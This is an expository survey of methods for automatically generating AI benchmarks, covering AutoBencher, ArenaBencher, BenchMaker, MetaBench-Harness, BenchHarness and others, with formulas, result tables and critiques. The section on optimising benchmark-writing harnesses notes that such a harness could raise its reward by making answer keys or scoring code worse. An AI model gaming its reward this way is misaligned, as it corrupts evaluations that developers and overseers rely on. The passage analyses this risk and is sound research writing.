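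### What AutoBencher optimises

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for each desired property of a benchmark. Suppose M models answer the questions on a topic, and aₘ is model m's accuracy.

difficulty = 1 − max aₘ

separability = (1/M) Σ |aₘ − ā|, where ā is the average accuracy

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between a and â

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, so it shows how much room is left for improvement. Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean accuracy. It ignores how the models rank, so a test on which weak models beat strong ones can still have high separability.

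Novelty compares models' accuracies on a new benchmark with those predicted by a linear regression on their accuracies on existing benchmarks. If the predictions rank the models correctly, novelty is 0, and the new benchmark adds no information about the ranking. MMLU has little novelty in this sense, because its ranking has a correlation of 0.94 with those from earlier tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. High novelty is harder to interpret, because random scores would also look novel.

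The search looks for the topic with the highest weighted sum:

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

Li and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 to bring the three terms to a similar scale. They also required topics to be reasonably important, since it is easy to find obscure facts that no model knows. For factual subjects, a topic needed a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. For mathematics, they removed unimportant topics by hand.

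### A round of the search

In each round, the designer model, GPT-4 Turbo, proposed five topics and wrote 50 questions on each. A target model answered the questions. The program then added each topic and the target model's accuracy on it to the next prompt, with a request for topics that would produce low accuracy. After eight rounds, the program calculated J for all the topics and chose the best. The designer model then wrote 300 to 500 questions on that topic.

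The search proposes topics based only on difficulty, because measuring separability and novelty requires results from all 17 models in the study. Those two properties count only in the final choice among topics already found, so the search can't move towards topics that separate models well.

To see how the final choice works, suppose three models, A, B and C, have scored 90%, 80% and 60% on an existing benchmark, and the designer model has proposed two topics.

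| Topic | A | B | C | Difficulty | Separability | Novelty | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Canals | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.5 | 1.57 |

For canals, the best model scores 60%, so the difficulty is 0.40. The mean score is 50%, and the three models are 0, 10 and 10 points away from it, which gives a separability of 0.067. The regression predicts the order A, B, C, but the actual order is B, A, C. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5, so novelty is also 0.5. The objective is 0.5 + 0.40 + 10 × 0.067, or 1.57, which is higher than the objective for railways, even though railways spreads the models twice as far apart.

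But the result is fragile. If A had answered five more of the 50 questions about canals correctly, and B five fewer, the models would have been in the expected order. Novelty would have been 0, J would have been 1.07, and railways would have ranked first. A score of 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so a change of five questions is quite likely.

AutoBencher has the same problem. Li and colleagues report that scores from sets of 50 questions have standard deviations of about 0.095 for novelty, 0.039 for difficulty and 0.022 for separability. Multiplying separability by 10 also raises its standard deviation to 0.22, which is more than the difference between the two topics in the example. The larger final set gives more precise scores, but the program has already chosen the topic by then.

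### Information hidden from the tested models

A model that writes questions from memory is mostly limited to questions it can answer, and other strong models can probably answer them too. AutoBencher therefore gives the question-writing model information that the tested models don't get.

For history, economics and science, the designer model writes questions and answers from Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes each question along with Python code whose output becomes the answer key. The tested models have to answer without running any code. For other languages, it writes the question in English, then uses a translation system to translate it.

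This hidden information was essential, at least in economics. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions without Wikipedia, the best models answered every question correctly and the median accuracy was 95%. Difficulty fell from 0.32 to 0, and separability fell from 0.026 to 0.004.

The advantage depends on which tools the tested models can use. A model that can search the web or run Python has the same information as the designer, so much of the difficulty may disappear. The test would still measure what a model knows without tools, but that is only part of its capability.

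Reliance on a source can also produce awkward questions. One published item on the Permian extinction asks what a carbon isotope ratio is "below normal", and the key is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". This makes sense to someone looking at the article, but a model without it has to guess what the question means. Reviewers still judged about 95% of the answer keys they checked to be correct, with error rates of about 3% in mathematics and economics and 7% in history and science. (Errors tend to be more common among the items that models fail.)

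### What AutoBencher found

AutoBencher's tests were generally harder than existing tests, and their rankings of models were harder to predict. To check whether this was due to the topics or to the way GPT-4 wrote the questions, Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to write about 50 questions on each of the same topics, with help from Wikipedia. The table compares the results with those for MMLU subjects.

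| Subject | Difficulty: MMLU | AutoBencher | People, same topics | Novelty: MMLU | AutoBencher | People, same topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Economics | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Science | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The topics account for some of the difficulty, but GPT-4's questions were considerably harder than human-written questions on the same topics. In science, the human-written questions were easier than those in MMLU.

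The comparison also weakens some of the paper's most striking examples. Google's Gemini Pro, usually about sixth or seventh of the 17 models, came close to last on AutoBencher's questions about Fordism (Henry Ford's system of mass production) and the Permian extinction. On questions written by people, it was again near the bottom for Fordism but fifth for the Permian extinction. Its weakness on Fordism therefore looks real, but its low rank on the Permian extinction may come from the particular questions GPT-4 wrote. The ranks are uncertain, though, because people wrote only 50 questions.

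Giving the search feedback, by including earlier scores in the prompt, raised difficulty from 0.26 to 0.44 in history, from 0.21 to 0.32 in economics, and from 0.14 to 0.48 in science. A run cost about $15 for the search and about $45 more to test all the models.

The evidence on separability is much weaker. Li and colleagues report that it improved in every domain, but their table shows that it fell in mathematics, from 0.178 to 0.122. (The table also shows that the multilingual test was easier than the existing one, with a difficulty of 0.11 against 0.61.) They report a rise in history from 0.031 to 0.042, but applying their formula to the accuracies they published for all 17 models gives a fall from about 0.15 on MMLU to 0.06 on AutoBencher. The same calculation gives falls from 0.15 to 0.07 in economics and from 0.13 to 0.09 in science. The published separability values are too small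 to have been calculated from all 17 models, so they may describe only a subset.

Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet tied for first on AutoBencher's science questions, at 50%. They had scored 81%, 69% and 71% on the MMLU science subjects. The new test left more room for improvement but didn't distinguish between the three best models.

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the search for errors more efficient in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*. Their method, SEA, searches 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs directly. It starts with random paragraphs, then tries others similar in meaning to those that produced many wrong answers. Across eight models, SEA's questions had an average error rate of 38%, against 30% for AutoBencher, at about a ninth of the cost per error. But SEA searched separately for each model, while AutoBencher gave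 all of them the same 2,000 questions, so some of the advantage may come from tailoring questions to each model. Tailored questions help a developer fix a model, but they don't give a fair comparison between models.

### Rewriting items against a pool of models

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the items of an existing benchmark one by one, which keeps the test closer to its original purpose than choosing topics freely would. It uses GPT-4o for all the writing and checking, in the following steps.

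1. GPT-4o reads an item and its answer and describes the ability the item tests, such as arithmetic in several steps.
2. It writes five candidate replacements that are meant to test the same ability.
3. It then acts as a judge and rejects candidates with a wrong answer or a different purpose.
4. Three models, drawn at random from a pool of six, attempt the remaining candidates. The program gives each candidate the models' average loss, a number that is higher when they do worse.
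5. The three candidates with the highest loss become examples in the next prompt. After three rounds, the hardest candidate replaces the original item.

The search uses a pool of models because a quirk of one model can make a question hard for it but trivial for others. A benchmark made of such questions would be unfair to the model used in the search. Averaging over several models favours questions that are hard for all of them, and the program draws each model about equally often so that none has too much influence.

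Liu and colleagues compared using three feedback models per item with using one. They tested both versions on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), and a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. For the harmful requests, difficulty is the share that the safest model failed to refuse. The values are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Difficulty: original | One model | Three models | Separability: original | One model | Three models |
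|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 36.3 | 41.4 | 15.2 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.4 | 43.3 | 47.0 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Harmful requests | 5.2 | 13.4 | 24.2 | 17.1 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

Using three models makes every benchmark harder than using one. But with three models, separability falls below the original on all three benchmarks, although the paper's abstract says separability improved. It falls because the selection rule favors items that every sampled model fails, and those items don't separate the models.

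ArenaBencher also aims for fairness, which conflicts directly with separability. Fairness is 100 minus the average deviation in the models' failure rates. A failure rate is 100 minus accuracy, so this deviation equals separability. Fairness and separability therefore always add up to 100, as 84.8 and 15.2 do for the original GSM8K, and no update can improve both. If all models failed equally often, the test would be perfectly fair but couldn't rank them.

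The remedy is to favor items that separate stronger models from weaker ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating tests of safety, security and privacy, gives this separability the highest weight in item selection. ArenaBencher could do something similar by keeping the candidates that its stronger models solve and its weaker ones fail. The resulting benchmark might be easier, but it would be more useful for comparing models.

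Other systems have kept difficulty as the main criterion. *BenchEvolver* (2026) takes programming problems that models nearly always solve and rewrites them over several rounds, rejecting any version that isn't harder than the last or that fails a judge's review. It pools the solve rates of several target models, so it could have the same problem.

Three annotators checked 100 of ArenaBencher's new GSM8K items and accepted 96 as correct and 95 as testing the original ability. One rejected item replaced a question that involved distances, multiplication and subtraction. The new version added a division step and left out a time limit needed to solve it. Searching for questions that models fail rewards unsolvable items like this one.

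The experiments were also limited to six small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, all far weaker than GPT-4o. The same six models provided both the feedback and the final scores, so the experiments don't test whether the difficulty transfers to held-out models.

### What goes wrong with plain prompting

BenchMaker has a model write test items from a user's description of what the test should measure. It doesn't need a topic search or an existing benchmark. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with a plain prompt to GPT-4o mini and compared the results with human-written benchmarks.

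They found three main faults. The generated items were more repetitive than the human ones in both wording and content. The model had little control over difficulty, since the levels it assigned were almost unrelated to how often other models failed the items. Many answers were also wrong, especially in mathematics.

BenchMaker addresses each fault. To vary the items, it gives the model a random combination of attributes for each one, has the model write five candidates, and keeps the candidate whose wording differs most from the items already in the prompt.

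To reduce wrong answers, the model checks its work after each step and starts again if it finds an error. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the answer key, the model compares the reasoning behind both and chooses one.

The same attempts give a better measure of difficulty than the model's own ratings. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model to rate the difficulty of language-understanding items, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.09 with other models' error rates. The model's own error rate had a correlation of 0.42. To get harder items, the program shows the model the hardest ones so far, along with strategies such as adding reasoning steps, and asks for a harder one.

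Yuan and colleagues added these remedies one at a time on the mathematics task. Answer correctness in the table is a score from a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, adjusted so that the human benchmark gets 1.

| Version | Answer correctness | Correlation of labelled and actual difficulty | Error rate on hardest items | Correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.69 | 0.12 | 57% | 0.65 |
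| + more varied items | 0.66 | 0.17 | 55% | 0.78 |
| + checks after each step | 0.93 | 0.17 | 48% | 0.79 |
| + comparison of conflicting answers | 0.99 | 0.20 | 43% | 0.85 |
| + difficulty from own attempts | 0.99 | 0.42 | 43% | 0.85 |
| + hardest items as examples | 0.97 | 0.47 | 60% | 0.90 |
| + difficulty strategies (full BenchMaker) | 0.92 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.93 |
| Human benchmark | 1.00 | 0.18 | 65% | – |

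Correcting the answer keys lowered the error rate on the hardest items from 55% to 43%, which suggests that a good part of the earlier difficulty came from wrong keys. The last two steps made the items harder again, but the correctness of the answer keys fell from 0.99 to 0.92, so some of the new difficulty may also come from wrong keys.

The judge's scores also call for some caution. On the language-understanding task, BenchMaker scored 1.03 for correctness, slightly above the human benchmark. But when the researchers reviewed 80 generated items by hand, they found three wrong answers and three confusing questions. That is an error rate of 7.5%, though with so few items the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%. The judge flagged five items, only three of which were among the six faulty ones.

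The last column of the table is the main evidence that BenchMaker's tests work. Across 21 models, scores on these tests correlated with scores on the human-written benchmark at 0.93 in mathematics, 0.95 in commonsense reasoning and 0.97 in language understanding. Each item costs half a cent, which makes the tests a very cheap substitute for ones written by people.

However, such close agreement would be a failure by AutoBencher's criteria, because a test that reproduced the ranking from existing benchmarks would have a novelty near 0. Whether agreement is desirable depends on what the new test is for. It is reassuring when someone wants fresh items to replace leaked ones, or a test for a specialised use where no benchmark exists. It doesn't help much when the existing benchmark is saturated, because a correlation across 21 models can be high even if the new test can't separate the best few.

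### Agent tasks built from recorded steps

These methods produce questions with short answers. Tasks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, are harder to generate because a small change can make them impossible. For example, a web page may not contain the information needed to answer a new question. TRACE avoids this by having an agent find a solution first and then write the question.

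*Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou et al., 2025) illustrates this with a question about the name of Taylor Swift's debut album. A proposer agent suggests ways to make the task harder, such as looking into the people in her music videos. An executor agent then explores the web using these suggestions. It finds the actor in the video for a song on the album, then a television series he starred in, and then his music career. It records every action and result, and writes a new question based on the path it took. To answer it, the solver has to identify the actor from the video and the series, and name his debut album.

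A third agent, the validator, repeats each recorded step and checks that it gives the same result. It also checks the logic of the whole path and whether the answer is unique. Finally, another model tries the task without seeing the recorded steps, and the program rejects tasks that this model solves reliably. This check removed about 40 tasks per round.

Repeating the steps is good evidence that a solution exists, which ArenaBencher's judge can't guarantee. But it doesn't prove that the answer is the only correct one, and web pages can change after the check. Guo and colleagues did not have people review all the tasks, and they acknowledge that some faults may remain. They also don't pass the validator's verdicts back to the proposer, so the system discards failed attempts without learning from them.

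The team applied two rounds of this to GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require browsing, reading files and other tools.

| Model | Original GAIA | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |

The tasks became much harder, but the scores also moved closer together. By AutoBencher's formula, separability fell from 0.082 to 0.041 and then to 0.018. The second-round accuracies are consistent with a total of 69 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of 4 or 5 points. The test could therefore no longer distinguish the four models, as with a saturated benchmark, except that the scores were near the bottom of the scale.

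This doesn't always happen. Guo and colleagues also applied four rounds to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The accuracies of three models of very different sizes fell from 94%, 73% and 57% to 72%, 53% and 39%, so the gaps between them stayed almost as wide. These models were further apart to begin with, and none came close to zero accuracy.

### Adding a review of the benchmark

A more recent system, AutoBenchmark, gives one agent control of the whole process, from choosing what to measure to writing the tasks and the grading rules. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used it to create tests of AI research skills, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as the designer. After each round, the agent receives the target models' results and judge models' assessments of the benchmark. A version can become the basis for the next only if it passes all the judges' checks, including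 whether the tasks are feasible and measure the intended skill.

In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility check. The program went back to the third version, whereas a search guided only by difficulty would have continued from the fifth. In the eighth round, the program produced a version that scored 43.5 and passed every check.

Without human help, however, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0. When people chose the subject and provided detailed instructions and source material, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 on the resulting test of judging whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. It scored 83.1 on a version built from a one-sentence instruction. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent also picked its own subject. The detailed version added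 both instructions and sources, so the experiment doesn't show which of them lowered the score.

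## Optimising the program that writes the benchmark

The methods in the last two sections change a generator's settings, a list of topics or the questions themselves, but mostly leave the program around them unchanged. That program, called the harness, is the set of prompts, tools and checks a language model uses to build a benchmark. A fault in the harness, such as an unclear instruction about how to format an answer, affects every item it produces, and rewriting items one at a time won't remove the fault.

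In 2026 several teams gave models control over more of the program that writes the benchmark. MetaBench-Harness has a model edit the harness after every round. BenchHarness and BenchMeUp keep an outer program that people wrote, but a model plans each new benchmark within it. Evolution of Benchmark searches over the code of mathematical test problems.

### From solving tasks to writing them

MetaBench-Harness adapts an idea that Lee, Nair and colleagues used in *Meta-Harness* (2026) to help models solve tasks. An agent reads the code, execution records and scores of earlier harnesses, then writes new versions. In *HERO* (2026), which uses Meta-Harness as a comparison on code-writing tasks, GPT-5 writes three candidate harnesses per round. The program measures their performance and keeps the original if none does better.

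Optimising a harness is riskier when it writes benchmarks than when it solves tasks, where its score improves only if its answers match a key that someone else wrote. A harness that writes a benchmark also writes the answer keys and the scoring code, and its score improves when models fail, so it could raise its score by making the keys or the code worse.

### How MetaBench-Harness rewrites itself

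Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBench-Harness*, start from an existing benchmark, whose items they call seeds. Claude Sonnet 5 does nearly all the work. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 itself and GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, take each new test. The reward rises with the difference between their scores, s₁ and s₂, and falls with their average. The paper describes this in words and gives no formula, but the simplest version would be

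r = |s₁ − s₂| − (s₁ + s₂)/2

If the first model is the stronger one, this equals 0.5s₁ − 1.5s₂. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the stronger model gets everything right and the weaker one gets everything wrong. The checks on each task matter a great deal because an impossible test has a reward of 0, while a sound test on which the models score 80% and 60% has a reward of −0.5.

The harness is a set of instruction files and configuration settings. In each round, an outer loop edits these files (steps 1 to 3) and an inner loop follows them (steps 4 to 7).

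1. Claude reads the stored harness files, earlier benchmarks, scores and failure reports, and proposes three to five changes.
2. It rates each proposal from 1 to 5 on ten points, including difficulty, discrimination and reliable scoring. It rejects any proposal that weakens the automatic checks or adds difficulty through ambiguity.
3. It chooses one proposal, or sometimes two or none, and edits the files.
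4. It turns seeds into candidate scenarios and keeps ten that differ from each other and from the seeds.
5. For each scenario it writes tasks and a scoring program. The program has to accept a correct answer, reject a wrong one and report a malformed one. In mathematics, separate code must also reproduce the answer.
6. The two models attempt the tasks.
7. An audit decides whether to make each scenario harder, keep it as it is or replace it. The target is an average score between 25% and 65%.

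This search is less strict than the one in *HERO*. Claude chooses between proposals by rating them, without running each one to see what benchmark it would produce. The measured scores only inform the next round's proposals. The procedure applied 20 of 23 proposals in the coding experiment and 10 of 12 in mathematics. It returns the benchmark from the last round, even if an earlier one had a higher reward.

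Claude also proposes the changes, rates them, writes the tasks and takes the test. *GDPevo* (2026), an automatically built benchmark of business tasks, recommends against this. When one agent produces the tasks, answers, scoring code and review in the same context, all four may share the same mistakes.

### Ten rounds of coding problems

The seeds for the coding experiment came from CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. The table shows the in-loop scores, with r calculated from the simple formula above.

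| Round | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Difference (points) | Average | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 25.8% | 4.2 | 27.9% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 94.8% | 59.1% | 35.7 | 77.0% | −0.41 |
| 3–4 | 78.5% | 39.6% | 38.9 | 59.1% | −0.20 |
| 10 | 83.9% | 29.3% | 54.6 | 56.6% | −0.02 |

Most of the first round's apparent difficulty came from formatting errors. Of 180 attempts, 121 failed because of their format, for instance because the model had put explanatory text around its answer. Claude changed the harness to require explicit answer markers, and its own score rose from 30% to 95%. A search that only rewrote questions might have kept the formatting failures and counted them as difficulty.

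This is the paper's best evidence for editing the harness. It also shows the limits of the reward, because the repair made r worse under the simple formula. Claude found the fault by reading the failure reports, and a search guided only by r might have reversed the repair.

The later rounds made the tasks harder, though progress stalled between rounds 5 and 7. Some changes made tasks easier instead, such as asking a model to certify reasoning it had already mastered. The harness then began to retire scenarios that had not become harder after two attempts.

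### Results on models outside the loop

Chen and colleagues also tested three held-out models, with and without extended reasoning. The final tests have 100 coding items and 30 mathematics items. The mathematics seeds came from AIME 2024, which also has 30 problems.

| Model | CodeContests: original | Final | AIME: original | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (in the loop) | 83.5% | 83.9% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
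| GPT-5.4, no reasoning (in the loop) | 58.6% | 29.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 78.8% | 77.0% | 90.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 93.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 79.9% | 58.5% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 73.6% | 39.6% | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, no reasoning | 69.4% | 73.9% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 45.8% | 27.8% | 76.7% | 10.0% |

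On coding, the final test is barely harder than the original for Claude or for DeepSeek with reasoning. It mainly separates models that reason at length from those that don't. The gap between DeepSeek's scores with and without reasoning grew from 5 points to 37. This closely matches what the loop was optimising, since the weaker model in the loop was GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Kimi is an exception, because its score without reasoning rose slightly.

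The AIME scores fell much further, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the three held-out models with reasoning grew from 7 points to 37. Claude lost only 10 points, moving from below all three on the original problems to above all three on the final ones. The reward directly favours tasks that Claude solves and GPT-5.4 doesn't, though a model may also do well on its own test for other reasons.

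The reward can't explain the fall in the held-out scores. GPT-5.4 had solved only 2 of the 30 original problems, so the difference between the two in-loop models was already 67 points, and by the last round it had shrunk to 53. Under the simple formula, r fell from 0.27 to 0.17, so the final test was worse than the original by the loop's standard.

Contamination may also have contributed to the drop, since the AIME 2024 problems had been public for years and this may have raised the original scores. Kimi's score without reasoning fell from 83% to 33% in the first round, which fits this explanation, but the study does not test it.

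The limit on answer length may also have lowered some scores. Each held-out model could produce up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Kimi with reasoning used an average of 28,982 on the final AIME test, up from 14,218 on the original, so many of its answers probably reached the limit before the model had finished. Some may have failed only because the model ran out of tokens, although Chen and colleagues take the longer reasoning as evidence that the tasks are sound.

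### What editing the harness contributed

The ablations, which remove parts of the system, also use AIME. The two Qwen models are smaller ones trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Version | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 32B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Prompting without feedback | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
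| Fixed harness | 81.7% | 76.7% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| Full system | 32.2% | 54.4% | 14.4% | 8.9% | 4.4% |

When Claude wrote problems without any feedback, they were easier than the originals. The inner loop alone made them somewhat harder, and adding the outer loop increased their difficulty by far the most. If these results are taken at face value, most of the added difficulty comes from editing the harness.

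The first-round results make this less certain. In the full system's first round, DeepSeek scored 62.5%, Kimi 66.7% and Gemini 16.7%, already well below their scores with the fixed harness. The account of the coding experiment suggests that the first round ran before any edits to the harness. If that was also true for AIME, two runs of nearly the same harness produced tests of very different difficulty, and much of the apparent benefit could be variation between runs. Kimi's result for the full system also has a reported spread of 22 points, and a score on 30 items has a standard error of up to 9 points. Repeating the whole search several times with and without the outer loop would give a much better estimate of the benefit.

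### Changes in what the tasks test

One coding seed gives the model a list of non-zero numbers, a, and asks for a second list, b, such that the products aᵢbᵢ add up to zero. By round 5, this had become a task where the model reads a Python program that checks such answers, finds a planted error in it, and supplies a wrong answer that the program accepts.

The planted error is a loop over range(n − 1), which skips the last element. If the loop adds up the products of matching elements in (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 5), it gives 0 instead of 5. By round 9 the error appeared only if the list contained a duplicate and had an odd length above 1,000.

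Finding such errors is a useful skill, and the task is probably harder than the seed. But it tests code auditing, while the seed tests whether a model can construct a solution. About 30% of the final coding tasks shift from solving a problem to examining someone else's solution, so a low score on the new benchmark doesn't show that a model is weak at competitive programming.

The mathematics tasks stayed closer to their seeds, but they cover much less ground. One seed asks how many ways there are to place white and black chips on a 5 × 5 grid so that each row and column has chips of only one colour and no further chip can be added. The solution is short. Give every row and column a colour, and place a chip wherever the two match. Either the rows and the columns both include both colours, or everything is the same colour, so the answer is

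(2⁵ − 2)² + 2 = 902

In round 1 the grid became 4 × 4 with two blocked cells and an answer of 150, which is correct if the blocked cells share no row or column. By round 5 the grid was 3 × 5, but the central idea was the same. A 3 × 5 grid has (2³ − 2)(2⁵ − 2) + 2, or 182, complete arrangements, and the model has to discard those that use any of four flagged cells, which leaves 14.

In an analysis by Claude Fable 5, 80% of the final AIME tasks required reasoning about arrangements that nothing can be added to, and 90% required counting by cases, so most of the test may come from this one seed or a few like it. 70% of the tasks also required a specific structured output format. The original competition includes algebra, geometry and number theory, so the fall in scores reflects difficulty with careful counting more than with competition mathematics as a whole.

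### The quality audit

Claude Opus 5 then compared each new task with its seed on three criteria: reasonableness (whether the task is valid and a real development of the seed), competency (whether it measures the intended ability), and robustness (whether the scoring program reliably separates right answers from wrong ones).

| Criterion | Agreement with people | CodeContests: average of all rounds | Final round | AIME: average of all rounds | Final round |
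|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | 85% | 91% | 95% | 83% | 90% |
| Competency | 68% | 61% | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Robustness | 85% | 62% | 90% | 69% | 93% |
| All three | 80% | 44% | 70% | 49% | 70% |

Quality was higher in the last round than on average, but it didn't rise steadily. Robustness collapsed in round 8 of the coding experiment and round 4 of the AIME experiment, and stopping the search in either round would have produced a much worse test.

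Even in the last round, 30% of tasks failed at least one check, or 9 of the 30 on AIME. In the worst case, if every model missed all nine because of their faults, DeepSeek's 10 correct answers would be out of 21, or 48%, still far below its original 90%. Claude's 19 correct answers would be 90% of the 21. Faulty tasks therefore can't account for DeepSeek's fall, but they could account for most of what Claude got wrong. This estimate depends on the judge, which agreed with people only 68% of the time on competency, the criterion that matters most for construct validity.

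### Building a benchmark from a request

In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) present BenchHarness, which starts from a plain-language request, such as one for a test of whether a model can follow one speaker while others talk over them. They designed it to reuse data that people have already labelled. The harness stays fixed, and feedback changes only the guidance for writing new items.

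A planner divides the request into one to three subtasks, searches for suitable datasets, inspects samples, and decides how many items to make from each dataset. An executor then takes one sample at a time, considers two or three ways to turn it into a question, chooses one, and builds the item with tools that, for example, generate speech, overlap voices or blur an image. A review step can return the item for one revision before the final decision to accept or reject it.

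In one example, the executor starts with a photograph of a German Shepherd and its breed label. It looks up the breed's history and finds that these dogs patrolled the edges of unfenced grazing land. The finished question describes how a dog and its human handlers share the work, and asks which change would replace the breed's traditional role while leaving the dog something useful to do. To answer, a model has to recognise the breed and know its history.

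A weaker model takes the finished test, and an agent examines its wrong answers. The agent first checks whether each answer key is valid, and ignores the error if it can't confirm the key. It compares the remaining errors with correct answers to similar items, then writes guidance about what made the items hard for the model. The executor uses this guidance to build new items from the original data. This is safer than treating every failure as a sign of difficulty, since a wrong key shouldn't influence the next round. However, the same model builds and checks the items, so it may confirm some of its own mistakes.

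### Quality and difficulty of the BenchHarness tests

Xiong and colleagues used GPT-6.1-Sol to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each. Seven combine images and text, five combine audio and text, and four combine all three. Human reviewers judged 98.2% of the 3,200 items correct, leaving 59 faulty. The share judged correct ranged from 96% to 100% across the benchmarks.

GPT-6.1-Sol helped the reviewers check the answers, but people made the final decision. This may have hidden some errors, because a reviewer is less likely to notice a mistake that the model also makes. The geography test offers slight evidence of such shared mistakes. Reviewers found 7 faulty items, but GPT-6.1-Sol's answers differed from the key on only 3 of the 200, so it must have agreed with the key on at least 4 of the faulty ones.

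The seven image-text tests were far harder for the model that provided the feedback than for the strongest models.

| Model | Average on seven image-text tests | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (built the tests) | 95.4% | 91.5–98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 84.0–98.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 91.5% | 88.5–93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.2% | 56.0–92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (gave feedback) | 63.8% | 57.5–68.0% |

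A benchmark on which the best model scores 95% has little room left to measure progress, especially as about 2% of the items on these seven tests are faulty. The refinement step targeted weaknesses in Qwen3.8-27B, so it couldn't directly find questions that GPT-6.1-Sol would miss. Using a stronger model for feedback might produce harder tests, but the main experiments don't test this.

For six of the benchmarks, Xiong and colleagues also compared scores on the new items with scores on the original tasks from the same data. Models had scored 80% to 100% on the originals, and scored 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new items. The differences between pairs of models grew by 2.9 to 27.3 points. This shows that old data can yield useful new questions. However, the new items often test something else. For example, knowing how a breed of dog herded sheep is different from recognising it in a photograph.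 The lower scores therefore don't show that the original skill has become harder to demonstrate.

The tests with audio are harder to judge. None of the five models that took the nine tests scored above 71% on any of them, but GPT-6.1-Sol was not among those models. The judge models read transcripts, so they could not check whether a listener could make out the overlapping voices. On one test, in which speech and text both suggest the same wrong interpretation of a photograph, two models scored 1.5%, far below chance, so the suggestion evidently misled them.

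### What the parts of BenchHarness contribute

Xiong and colleagues compared the harness with a single agent that had the same tools, on three of the benchmarks and with four different models as builders. The harness raised the average judge score from 78.2 to 92.1 out of 100 for testing the requested skill, and from 91.2 to 95.8 for valid answers. GPT-6.1-Sol was one of the two judges.

They also removed one part at a time and recorded how many candidate items passed the final review.

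| Version | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 76.7% |
| Without refinement | 67.7% |
| Without the detailed dataset search | 53.2% |
| Without dividing the request into subtasks | 41.0% |
| Without the structured executor | 18.8% |

The structured steps for writing an item matter most. Refinement has a smaller effect, and the judges gave similar quality scores with and without it. The ablation doesn't include scores for models taking the tests, so it is unclear whether refinement makes a benchmark harder or better at distinguishing between models.

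### Executable tasks from real software projects

Benchmarks for software tools need real code that another researcher can download, build and test. Setting this up by hand takes a long time, and a project that runs on one machine often fails on another. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) turns a written specification into a set of tasks built on such code, but it doesn't use any model's score to adjust their difficulty.

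A specification might require real bugs from popular Java projects, each with a test that reveals the bug. Claude Opus 5 first turns vague terms into rules, for example defining "popular" as at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also writes a shared construction plan, and another model call reviews the rules and the plan. Search agents then look for suitable bug fixes, and cheaper agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash turn them into tasks.

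One such fix corrected an identifier that had become too long. The construction agent splits the developers' change into one patch that repairs the program and another that adds the test. The test must fail on the old version, pass on the repaired one, and fail again when the repair is removed. An empty patch must not count as a solution.

After each stage, BenchMeUp runs the agent's scripts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from earlier work. This step was essential because 108 of the 198 tasks that the system eventually built had failed at least once in a fresh container after working in the agent's own. Builds that relied on leftover files or software caused nearly half of the 170 failures.

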